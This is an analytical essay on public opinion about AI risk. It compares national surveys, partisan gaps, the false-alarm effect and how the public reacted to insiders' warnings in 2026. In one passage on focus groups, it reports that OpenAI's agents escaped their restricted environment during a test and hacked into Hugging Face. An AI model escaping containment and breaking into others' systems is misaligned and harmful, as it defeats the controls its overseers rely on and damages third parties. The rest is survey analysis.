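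A national history can seem to explain almost any result after the fact. The memory of Hiroshima, for example, might make a war driven by an AI race easy to imagine, or it might make AI look mild by contrast. The predictions below are therefore based on one version of the hypothesis, that people find an AI scenario more credible when it resembles a danger from their own country's past.

| Country | Relevant history | AI scenario that people should find unusually credible |
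|---|---|---|
| Japan | Atomic bombings in 1945, Fukushima reactor accident in 2011 | War driven by an AI race, and loss of control |
| Germany | Mass movement against nuclear power, which doubted that experts could control it | Loss of control |
| France | Reliance on nuclear power, own nuclear weapons | None in particular |
| Poland | Fallout from Chernobyl in 1986, a war next door in Ukraine | War driven by an AI race |
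| United Kingdom | Own nuclear weapons, long public debate about climate change | War and slow social harm, both moderately |
| United States | Cold War, climate change disputed between the parties | War driven by an AI race |
| China | Own nuclear weapons, rivalry with the United States | War driven by an AI race |
| Poorer countries such as Kenya and India | Droughts and floods made worse by emissions from richer countries | Slow social harm |

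Anyone who remembers the atomic bombings of 1945 is now about 80 or older, so the prediction about Japan depends on schools, memorials and films having passed the story on.

### What the international surveys asked

The predictions concern particular scenarios, but most international surveys ask about AI in general. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) describes the largest recent one, a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. Between January and June 2025, Pew asked people in each country whether they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both, a question it asks Americans every year. Someone who answers "more concerned" may be thinking of job losses, faked videos or extinction.

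The AI Monitor, a yearly survey by the polling company Ipsos, asks whether products and services that use AI make people nervous or excited. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, the newest edition covers 32 countries, where an average of 50% said they were nervous. In Britain, 62% were nervous and 29% were excited. The question is about products, so it has even less to do with catastrophe than Pew's.

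The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, has the widest reach. In 2021 Gallup interviewed 125,000 people in 121 countries. The foundation's *A Digital World* reports that 39% expected AI mostly to help people in their country over the next 20 years, while 28% expected it mostly to harm them. Its *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) shows that Gallup did not repeat the question in 2023 or 2025, although it asked about climate change in every round. The poll can therefore track the climate narrative around the world but not its relation to current views of AI.

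The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) covers AI and the older dangers in a single questionnaire. In November 2025, 11,099 people in the G7 countries, Brazil, China, India and South Africa rated 32 risks to their own country. They answered five questions about each risk: how great it was overall, how soon it might happen, how bad the damage would be, whether it was growing, and how well prepared the country was. The five answers add up to a score from 0 to 100. The list included the use of nuclear weapons, climate change, a future pandemic and "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence", a single item that combines every AI threat model.

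Only one of these international surveys is known to cover a specific threat model. In June 2025 researchers questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about loss of control at around 60%, citing this survey and a British government study from 2023. People in the five countries nevertheless ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, and 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. An overall figure of 60% cannot test the hypothesis, which predicts that Germans will be more concerned than the French. (A nine-country study of military AI comes closer to the war scenario, but it bears mainly on which rules people would support.)

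Whether AI counts as a leading worry depends on how pollsters ask. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. The 15 countries included all five from the June 2025 survey, four of which have histories that should produce different fears, but an average across countries hides the differences between them.

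### General concern in 25 countries

Pew's results give the best country-by-country comparison. The next table shows the participating countries covered by the predictions, which excludes China. The fourth column gives the share who were more concerned than excited among people who leaned one way, leaving out those who were equally concerned and excited.

| Country | More concerned | More excited | Concerned, among those who leaned one way | Heard or read a lot about AI |
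|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 83% | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 13% | 75% | 41% |
| Poland | 37% | 15% | 71% | 34% |
| France | 35% | 15% | 70% | 52% |
| Kenya | 31% | 17% | 65% | 12% |
| Germany | 29% | 17% | 63% | 51% |
| Japan | 28% | 16% | 64% | 53% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 20% | 55% | 17% |
| India | 19% | 16% | 54% | 14% |

Japan and Germany were among the rich countries least concerned about AI, and France was six points above Germany. If nuclear history made people wary of AI in general, Japan and Germany should be near the top and France near the bottom. With a little over 1,000 people interviewed in a typical country, the gap between France and Germany is probably more than sampling error.

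Comparing countries with similar histories leads to the same conclusion. Italy closed its nuclear power stations after a referendum in 1987 and rejected nuclear power again in 2011, so it has at least as long a record of opposition as Germany. Yet 50% of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 29% of Germans. Five of Pew's 25 countries have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed having them. On average, 33% of people in those five were more concerned than excited, compared with 35% in the other 20.

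The climate narrative explains national differences no better than the nuclear one. In the Munich survey, Brazilians and Indians both rated environmental dangers as the most serious risks to their country. But in the Pew survey, 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 19% of Indians, the second-lowest share among the 25 countries.

Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports a similar mismatch. In a nine-country survey, 41 to 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or did not know, although these countries have very different nuclear histories. France and Hungary depend heavily on nuclear power, Germany and Italy abandoned it, and Poland has never had a nuclear power station.

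None of this refutes the narrower prediction, because the Japanese could be relaxed about AI in daily life and still find a war driven by an AI race unusually easy to believe. In the Munich survey, they ranked three countries that might be involved in such a war among the top five of 32 risks, with China second, Russia fourth and North Korea fifth. But they rated only cyberattacks, which they ranked first, as more serious than a year earlier, so their rating of AI had not risen.

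Chinese opinion is harder to interpret. No risk scored above 38 out of 100 in China, while the top risk in Japan scored 70. The Munich Security Conference warns that people under an authoritarian government may not feel free to say what they think. A low Chinese score for AI would therefore be weak evidence about how Chinese people view AI in particular.

In the Munich surveys, AI climbed 12 places in the G7's ranking of risks between 2021 and 2025, while nuclear weapons did not move, climate change fell five places and a future pandemic fell 18. In Brazil, China, India and South Africa combined, AI rose five places and nuclear weapons fell four. Rankings are relative, so a danger can rise merely because others have faded. Still, AI moved up in both groups without any matching rise in the older dangers.

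### Why 25 countries are too few

Suppose that someone scored each country for the strength of its nuclear narrative and correlated the scores with concern about AI. By the usual 5% standard, a correlation *r* across *n* countries is distinguishable from zero if

|*r*| ≥ *t* ÷ √(*t*² + *n* − 2),

where *t* is a cut-off that depends on *n*. For 25 countries *t* is 2.07, and the threshold comes to about 0.40. For the five countries of the June 2025 survey it is 0.88, so only a near-perfect relationship would count.

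To be detected reliably, a true correlation must be well above the 0.40 threshold for statistical significance, because a true correlation of exactly 0.40 would fall short in about half of all surveys. With 25 countries, it must be about 0.53 to have the conventional 80% chance of detection. If nuclear history accounted for a tenth of the differences between countries, a respectable effect for a single cause, the correlation would be about 0.32, and a survey of 25 countries would detect it about one time in three.

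In Pew's figures for 25 countries, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI and the share who were mainly concerned about it have a correlation of 0.36, just under the threshold for statistical significance. That result is compatible with true values from about −0.04 to 0.66, or anything from no relationship to a strong one.

Those calculations treat each country as independent evidence, which overstates how much evidence there is. Countries often share news, trade and language, so Australia and Canada, for example, aren't two independent tests. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889. Adding more countries would help less than their number suggests.

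### Why country averages can mislead about people

Even a strong correlation across countries would not show that knowing about nuclear war changes what a person believes about AI. Inferring the behaviour of individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist William Robinson's classic 1950 demonstration used data from the 1930 census. Across the 48 states, those with a larger share of immigrants had lower illiteracy rates, with a correlation of −0.53. Among individuals, however, immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate, with a correlation of 0.12. The state-level correlation was negative because immigrants tended to settle in states where more of the native-born population could read.

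The reversal is possible because the relationship between two things in a whole population has two separate parts:

overall covariance = average covariance within countries + covariance between country averages.

Country averages reveal only the second part, which can have the opposite sign from the first.

The link between hearing about AI and worrying about it seems to reverse within countries. Countries where more people have heard a lot about AI tend to be somewhat more concerned. Within countries, Poushter and colleagues found that young adults, men, more educated people and those online almost constantly had generally heard more about AI. But older adults were more likely than the young to be mainly concerned in 18 of the 25 countries, in many countries women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned, and less educated people were generally more concerned. Neither pattern shows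 whether learning about AI makes people more or less worried.

The findings on income are similarly split. In the June 2025 survey, people in the lower income groups were substantially more concerned about AI's negative effects than respondents overall. But in Pew's data, concern was slightly higher on average in the 16 high-income countries (36%) than in the nine poorer ones (32%).

The same caution applies to the Japanese result. Japan has the strongest nuclear history of any country and a low level of general concern about AI, but the Japanese people who think most about Hiroshima may still be the most worried about AI. Testing this would require a survey that asks the same people about both subjects.

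### Other explanations for the differences

National wealth, rather than national memory, could explain these differences. Among Pew's countries, income per person correlates with awareness of AI at 0.81, far above the threshold. Its link with concern is much weaker, since even among high-income countries concern ranges from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy. The 2021 World Risk Poll even pointed in the opposite direction. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* described optimism in the countries that lead the technology and distrust in low-income regions. The two surveys may measure different things, since the World Risk Poll asked whether AI would help or harm in the next 20 years and Pew asked about AI in daily life. ChatGPT also appeared between them.

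Lloyd's Register Foundation suggested that familiarity with AI builds confidence in it. Pew's data support this within countries, where people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be excited about AI. But familiarity can't explain why Americans, who live where most of the leading AI companies are, were more concerned than people in almost every other country.

Trust in government fits the country figures better. In India, 89% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 19% were mainly concerned about AI. In Israel, the figures were 72% and 21%. In Greece, 22% trusted their country to regulate AI and 47% were mainly concerned, while in the United States the figures were 44% and 50%. Poushter and colleagues also found that people who were enthusiastic about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it, so the pattern appears among individuals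 too. The cause could run either way, since trust in the authorities could calm people's fears, and people who like a technology could see little need to doubt its regulators.

A country's economic outlook may also explain some of the differences. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which reports on the 30-country Monitor of 2025, found that excitement about AI seemed to follow countries' economic expectations. People may welcome any new technology if they expect to get richer, but fear losing what they have if they expect decline. This would help explain why India is calm about AI despite rating climate change as the top risk to the country.

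A popular explanation for Japan's relative calm is its fiction about robots. Children there have grown up with friendly machines such as Astro Boy and Doraemon, while the best-known American robots include the Terminator. Japan was calmer than the United States in Pew's survey, which fits this explanation, but Germany was as calm as Japan and has no comparable tradition of lovable robots. The stereotype that the Japanese are especially fond of robots has also done badly in direct tests. For a study published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave a questionnaire about robots to 467 people from seven countries. The Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype implies. However, the study is old, and its samples were not nationally representative, since about half of the participants came from online communities devoted to a robot dog.

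A shared language may matter more than any of these stories. In Pew's survey, an average of 46% of people in the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom were mainly concerned about AI, against 33% in the other 21 countries. Social Europe reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. People in English-speaking countries can follow American news about AI directly, including the warnings and political disputes. However, it is easy to construct such an explanation after seeing the figures, and people in Italy, Brazil and Greece were as worried as those in the English-speaking countries.

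### Translation and ways of answering

Some differences between countries may come from how survey questions are worded. The World Risk Poll described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", which encourages people to think of films, and the Munich item also mentions robots. For Pew's question, translators have to find equivalents for "concerned" and "excited". In French, for instance, "concerned" could be *préoccupé* or *inquiet*, which may not suggest the same degree of anxiety. Translators check this by having someone else translate the question back into English, but that catches errors of meaning better than differences in strength.

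People in different countries also use answer scales differently. In 1995, Chuansheng Chen and colleagues found that Japanese and Chinese school students chose the middle of a scale more often than American and Canadian students did. In Pew's survey, 55% of Japanese and 61% of South Koreans said they were equally concerned and excited, against 38% of Americans. Removing this middle answer, as the fourth column of the table does, puts Japan level with Germany and Kenya but still well below the United States, so a preference for the middle explains only part of the gap.

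Missing answers distort the comparison in poorer countries. About a quarter of Indians gave none of the three answers, against 2% of Americans. Pew also interviewed Indians, Kenyans and Nigerians face to face, most Europeans and the Japanese by telephone, and Americans mainly online. Some people are more willing to admit a worry in an online survey than to an interviewer.

### What Britons, Dutch people and Americans name unprompted

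Open questions avoid some of these problems because people answer in their own words. Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey suggests that 9% of Britons would have named AI, compared with 17% who picked it from YouGov's list a year earlier. By contrast, a larger share named climate change without a list than with one. Rethink Priorities suggested that the idea of extinction by AI may not have occurred to many people until they saw it in print, or that they may have feared it would sound silly.

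In the same survey, men were more likely than women to name nuclear weapons, and voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI. Like the Republicans in YouGov's American survey, Reform UK voters seldom named climate change, which may be why more of them chose a less common answer such as AI.

Britons have since become much more worried about AI, at least when pollsters ask about it. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, and 29% were very concerned. The American figure was similar, at 73% in September 2026, although the two countries were 11 points apart on Pew's question about daily life. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a further rise in worry after a week of warnings about AI in September 2026.

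Britons also have fairly definite ideas about what might go wrong with AI. When YouGov had an AI system interview UK residents in 2026, 32% brought up misuse and online harms, such as fraud, deepfakes and abuse, and 26% brought up ethics, fairness and social effects. People already know these harms from the news or their own inboxes, and nuclear war and climate change aren't needed to explain them. Work is also a familiar subject. According to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), nearly six in ten agreed with a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. One in five expected AI to cause civil unrest.

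The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, has asked a similar open question since December 2022. Respondents list, in order of probability, three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. Its report *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* explains that answers such as "robots" or "computers" count as AI, while "technology" does not. *Paper Summary* describes the organisation's first study, which also gave Dutch and American respondents news articles or videos about the danger and then questioned them again. Every respondent saw such material, so there was no comparison group to show how much of any change came from being asked twice.

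In that first study, about 11% of Dutch respondents and 7% of Americans named AI. Later figures, according to the campaign group PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, were 19% in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom and 15% in the United States. The Dutch were slightly ahead of the Americans both times, but in Pew's survey Americans were much more concerned about AI in daily life, by 50% to 34%, so a country's position depends on which fear the pollster measures. A four-point gap could also easily be due to chance with samples of 300, the size of the Observatory's later American survey.

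Comparisons between organisations are riskier still. The Observatory's figure for the United Kingdom is 19%, more than twice Rethink Priorities' 9%. The Observatory's rule accepts "computers", and Rethink Priorities weighted its sample to match the British population, which the earlier work had not done. Different organisations' figures for the same country can therefore vary more than one organisation's figures for different countries.

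American answers have changed faster than any difference between countries in this series. In the Observatory's data, the share of Americans naming AI rose from 7% to 15%, then to 24%. The country's nuclear and climate histories did not change in those years, so news about AI and experience of using it must account for most of the rise. An older narrative could still influence which reported dangers people took seriously.

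## Why some people discount AI warnings

In the Quinnipiac poll released on 30 September 2026, after three weeks of public warnings, a quarter of Americans were still not so concerned, or not concerned at all, that AI could threaten human survival. Experience with older dangers could have taught people to discount such warnings. Some may remember predictions of disaster that never came true. Others may see AI risk as the other party's cause, as many Republicans see climate change, or may distrust the people giving the warnings.

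### Predictions that seemed to fail

In 1968 the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed many people in that decade, but far fewer than he had predicted. In the 1990s engineers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and only minor faults occurred that day.

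Some people discount AI warnings because earlier warnings about AI and automation were not followed by clear signs of the harm they described. In 1964 a committee of American academics and activists told President Lyndon Johnson that automation would soon cut the link between work and income, but unemployment fell for most of the next five years. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of a text generator called GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

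People who remember such episodes may trust the next warning less, which psychologists call the false-alarm effect or the cry-wolf effect.

### What experiments and field studies found

In a 1984 book, the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described laboratory tests of how false alarms affect fear. Volunteers expected an electric shock, and then the experimenter cancelled it. When the experimenter threatened them with a shock again, they showed weaker physical signs of fear than the first time.

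Later experiments tested decisions instead of fear. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice over a series of simulated nights. A computer advised them, and its rate of false alarms differed between groups. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. People followed it more often and made better decisions when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing.

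Tornado warnings allow a test outside the laboratory, because the record of past warnings varies from place to place in the United States. Researchers measure it as

false-alarm ratio = warnings with no tornado ÷ all warnings.

Roughly three quarters of US tornado warnings have been false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. A one standard deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths.

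Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people were less likely to take protective action in counties where a higher share of tornado warnings were false alarms. But residents' impressions of how often the warnings were wrong did not match their county's actual record. This is hard to explain if people stop responding because they notice false alarms, so some other difference between counties may be partly responsible.

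The evidence for the effect is weaker for hurricanes. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) questioned coastal residents of the Carolinas after two evacuation orders in the summer of 1996. The false alarm in the first storm had little influence on whether people left before the second.

### Whether the effect transfers to AI

Unlike tornado warnings, which come from a single agency, concern a single danger and prove right or wrong within the hour, AI warnings come from many people, concern several dangers and seldom carry a date. Ehrlich's mistaken prediction of famine is poor evidence about the judgement of a machine-learning researcher in 2026. It could still lead people to discount the researcher's warnings if they place both in a familiar category, such as doomsayers, as the theory of anchoring describes.

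Many AI warnings also state a probability, and a quiet outcome does little to refute a small one. If ten independent warnings each describe a 10% chance of disaster, the probability that all ten pass without one is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Ten warnings in a row with no harm afterwards would therefore be unsurprising even if every warning had been accurate. The run would still count somewhat against the people who gave the warnings, because it would be certain if there had never been any danger. LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that stating the probability may also protect trust, though nobody seems to have tested this with AI warnings.

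A track record is a poor way to judge warnings of human extinction. No one would survive to point to a correct warning, so the record would look the same whether the danger had been large or small. This argument does not apply to predictions of famine or mass unemployment, events that would have left many witnesses.

The available opinion data show little sign that false alarms have reduced belief in AI dangers. Rethink Priorities sorted the reasons people gave in 2023 for rejecting the extinction statement into eight themes, which included "not yet" and science fiction but not the failure of earlier predictions. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 52% in both summer 2023 and June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). If three years without a catastrophe had discredited the warnings of 2023, that share would probably have fallen, though other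 news could have kept it up.

The test may have come too early, because the warnings of 2023 gave no deadline. Some newer ones do. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%, and Dario Amodei has said that AI "could" eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. If the jobs are still there in 2030, people will be able to cite Amodei's prediction as a reason to doubt the next warning, even though he only said "could".

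### Dangers that passed because people acted

Many people who issue warnings reply that some disasters failed to happen because the warnings worked. A good example is the ozone layer, which is recovering now that governments have phased out CFCs. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world without the phase-out and found that about two thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

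It is hard to assess how much harm the year-2000 bug repairs prevented. Programmers found and fixed real faults, and some unrepaired systems failed. Sceptics point out that several countries that spent much less on repairs also had little trouble. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from repairs made elsewhere.

The argument that disaster was averted because people heeded the warnings only partly holds for overpopulation. Higher-yielding wheat and rice did prevent a great deal of hunger, but plant breeders had begun that work long before Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* appeared.

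Without comparisons like these, someone whose prediction fails can always claim that the warning prevented the harm. Governments also cannot observe the same world without AI rules, so if they regulate AI and no catastrophe follows, many people will conclude that the worry was unnecessary. A prevented danger may therefore weaken the next warning as much as a false alarm would.

### Party and the two AI extinction questions

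In the United States, the best-known reason people discount climate change is their political party. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a March Pew survey in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted more federal climate policy. The gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked the question. If Republicans had learned from the climate dispute to reject scientists' predictions of disaster in general, they should also be much less likely than Democrats to believe that AI is dangerous.

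On the August 2025 choose-three question, however, Republicans were six points more likely than Democrats to pick AI. With the weighting adjustment used earlier for age groups, this gap has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so chance could have produced it.

Republicans were six points more likely than Democrats to pick AI, probably in part because more Democrats used one of their three picks on climate change. YouGov's tables allow a rough estimate of this effect. Out of every 100 Democrats, 89 answered, so they had up to 267 picks. Climate change took 56, and AI got 12 of the other 211, or 5.7%. Out of every 100 Republicans, 90 answered, so they had up to 270 picks. Climate change took 12, and AI got 18 of the other 258, or 7.0%. If Republicans had had only 211 picks left, the same rate would have given AI about 15 picks instead of 18, which cuts the gap from six points to three. Setting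 aside the picks for pandemics as well cuts it to about one. The calculation overstates the effect because many people didn't use all their picks, but the three-pick limit could account for most of the Republican lead.

It cannot explain the change since 2023 in answers to the separate question about concern, which set no limit on choices. That year, according to YouGov, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. Concern has since risen by 19 points among liberals but has hardly changed among conservatives.

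That change, or at least a party gap, predates the warnings of September 2026. In a YouGov survey from early 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. The question did not ask respondents to choose between AI and climate change.

### How far AI has followed climate change

The party gap on AI depends heavily on what pollsters ask. The table compares the climate figure with seven results on AI. The rows on a pause and on destroying humanity compare 2024 voters for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, and the other rows compare Democrats and Republicans.

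| View | Date | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government should do more about climate change | March 2026 | 87% | 31% | 56 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI development should pause | September 2026 | 58% | 44% | 14 |
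| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | September 2026 | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | Early 2026 | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |

The "very serious" figures come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and the figures on regulation and impact come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The results on a pause and on destroying humanity come from a Politico poll by the research firm Public First, as reported in the Express Tribune. The last row is a Pew result reproduced in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026).

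The widest of these partisan gaps on AI is less than half the size of the climate gap. The parties differ most on how serious the risks are and what the government should do, and much less on whether AI could destroy humanity. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) reported that the 17% of the public who called destruction "almost certain" were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters. Republicans' doubts about climate change have evidently not made most of them dismiss AI catastrophe.

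Climate change became a partisan subject over time. In the late 1990s, Gallup found Democrats and Republicans about equally likely to say that global warming had begun to have effects. By 2008 the gap exceeded 30 points, mostly because Democrats had become more convinced. Since 2023, opinion on AI has also shifted on one side of the ideological divide and stayed flat on the other, so AI may be at an early stage of the same process.

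Political scientists explain such splits partly by the cues people take from politicians they trust, since most people have little time to study a complicated issue. Trump has played down fears about AI and resisted calls for a slowdown, and Axios (2026) suggested in May that his enthusiasm may be reassuring some Republicans. In the Axios Harris poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the previous year. In April, 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably, according to Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026).

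If Trump's cue were strong, conservatives should have become less afraid, but they have not. Their concern about extinction is within a point of its 2023 level, and three in five of his voters see at least a moderate risk. He may have prevented their concern from rising, but no poll can show that directly. In the Annenberg surveys, Republican opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 39 to 54% between early spring and summer 2026, and the share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little about AI rose from 53 to 58%.

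Neither party yet has a clear advantage on AI, which may be the main difference from climate change. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while Democrats had a 14-point advantage on the environment. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that few Americans saw either party as better at handling AI. People who get no clear signal from a party have to judge a warning on other grounds, such as who gives it.

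### Distrust of the people who warn

Many of the best-known warnings come from people who build AI. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, and only 3% trusted them a lot. In an earlier Quinnipiac poll, in March 2026, 47% thought that AI development was in the hands of people who did not represent their interests, up from 37% in April 2025.

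Yet distrust of the leaders did not lead most people to dismiss the danger. In the September poll 73% were concerned about human survival, and since 74% distrusted the leaders, the two groups must overlap. The smallest possible overlap is

74 + 73 − 100 = 47% of all adults.

So at least 47 of every 74 distrustful people, or 64%, were concerned.

One explanation is that distrust of company leaders has two opposite effects. Someone who thinks these leaders are greedy has a reason to suspect that they exaggerate what AI can do, but also a reason to fear that they will handle it carelessly. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) found that 73% of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, which is a complaint about how the companies handle AI.

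Speakers can also gain credibility by arguing against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster and colleagues found that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than for weaker ones. An executive who calls his own product deadly could benefit in the same way, unless the audience suspects a sales pitch. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders believed their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI look powerful.

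Warnings from AI executives may persuade conservatives less than liberals. In July and August 2026, the messaging firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

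In the second round, the firm presented an incident instead of the three men. During a test that summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped their restricted environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to people across the political spectrum. Participants also began to mention films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, and in this case the films seem to have helped them picture the danger.

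The groups were small, and the firm did not assign people to scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as adding an admission of how much the danger sounded like Hollywood. The improvement could have come from any of these changes. Still, the theory of availability would predict this result, since an event that has happened is easier to picture than one an executive foresees. An actual escape also counters the objection that earlier warnings came to nothing.

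### The warnings of September 2026

The events of September 2026 were something like a natural test of whether the public discounts insiders' warnings. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had previously worked, was acting responsibly. Amodei then published an essay asking the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Musk and Altman endorsed it. Hubinger's estimate spread widely in the same weeks. Because Coxon had given up his job to speak, it was harder to accuse him of marketing than to accuse a chief executive of it.

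Polls taken before and after seem to show anything from almost no effect to an enormous one, depending on which are compared.

| Before | After | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|
| 27% of voters called AI extinction likely, June 2026 | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, 13–15 September | 36 points |
| 53% of adults thought AI likely to destroy humanity, October 2025 | The same 63% | 10 points |
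| 36% said AI was having a negative impact on society, August 2026 | 39%, same question, 17–20 September | 3 points |

The 27% baseline comes from The Argument, and the 53% baseline comes from a Yahoo News survey of 1,770 adults by YouGov (2025), as reported by SmarterArticles. The two differ by 26 points, although both surveys asked what was "likely". Neither used the Politico poll's scale, on which "moderate" is the middle answer, so the first two rises mix the effect of the warnings with the effect of changing the question.

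Only the last row repeats a question, which makes Reuters and its polling partner Ipsos the best guide. The September poll had a margin of error of three points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin on the change is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points,

so the three-point rise could be chance. Some 69% of respondents had followed the news about companies calling for slower development. If the warnings affected only those people, a three-point rise overall would mean about four points among them, and the data allow anything from no effect to about ten. The question was also about AI's present impact, which someone newly afraid of extinction might still describe as good.

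Quinnipiac found similarly little change in September, when 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same share as in March. Fear of AI was also high before the warnings. In Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, conducted in spring and published in October, AI harming politics ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026).

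Opinion on whether humanity will survive AI may have changed more than these questions show. YouGov's headline figures for liberals rose 19 points between 2023 and September 2026, but they don't show how much of that rise followed Coxon's resignation. The public was also hearing about the Hugging Face incident, disputes over data centres and an election campaign at the time. Still, most Americans did not dismiss the danger, as only 22% put the risk of AI destroying humanity at very small or none after a week of warnings from insiders whom most Americans distrust.

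### A talk at Harvard

A smaller study measured the same people before and after they heard one warning. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superhuman AI. He talked for 13 minutes, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for another 35. The audience asked questions afterwards.

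In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people in the audience. Both times, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 gave the same answer twice. Twenty-nine raised their estimate and six lowered it.

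| Had heard the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is relevant to the false-alarm effect because some of the audience had heard such warnings many times and others hardly at all. If repeated warnings without a catastrophe wore down belief, the people who had heard the most should have arrived more sceptical. But the audience's estimates of the risk before the talk were not significantly related to how much they had heard. Newcomers changed their estimates most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them. Two self-described experts lowered their estimates, but that is too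 few to support a conclusion.

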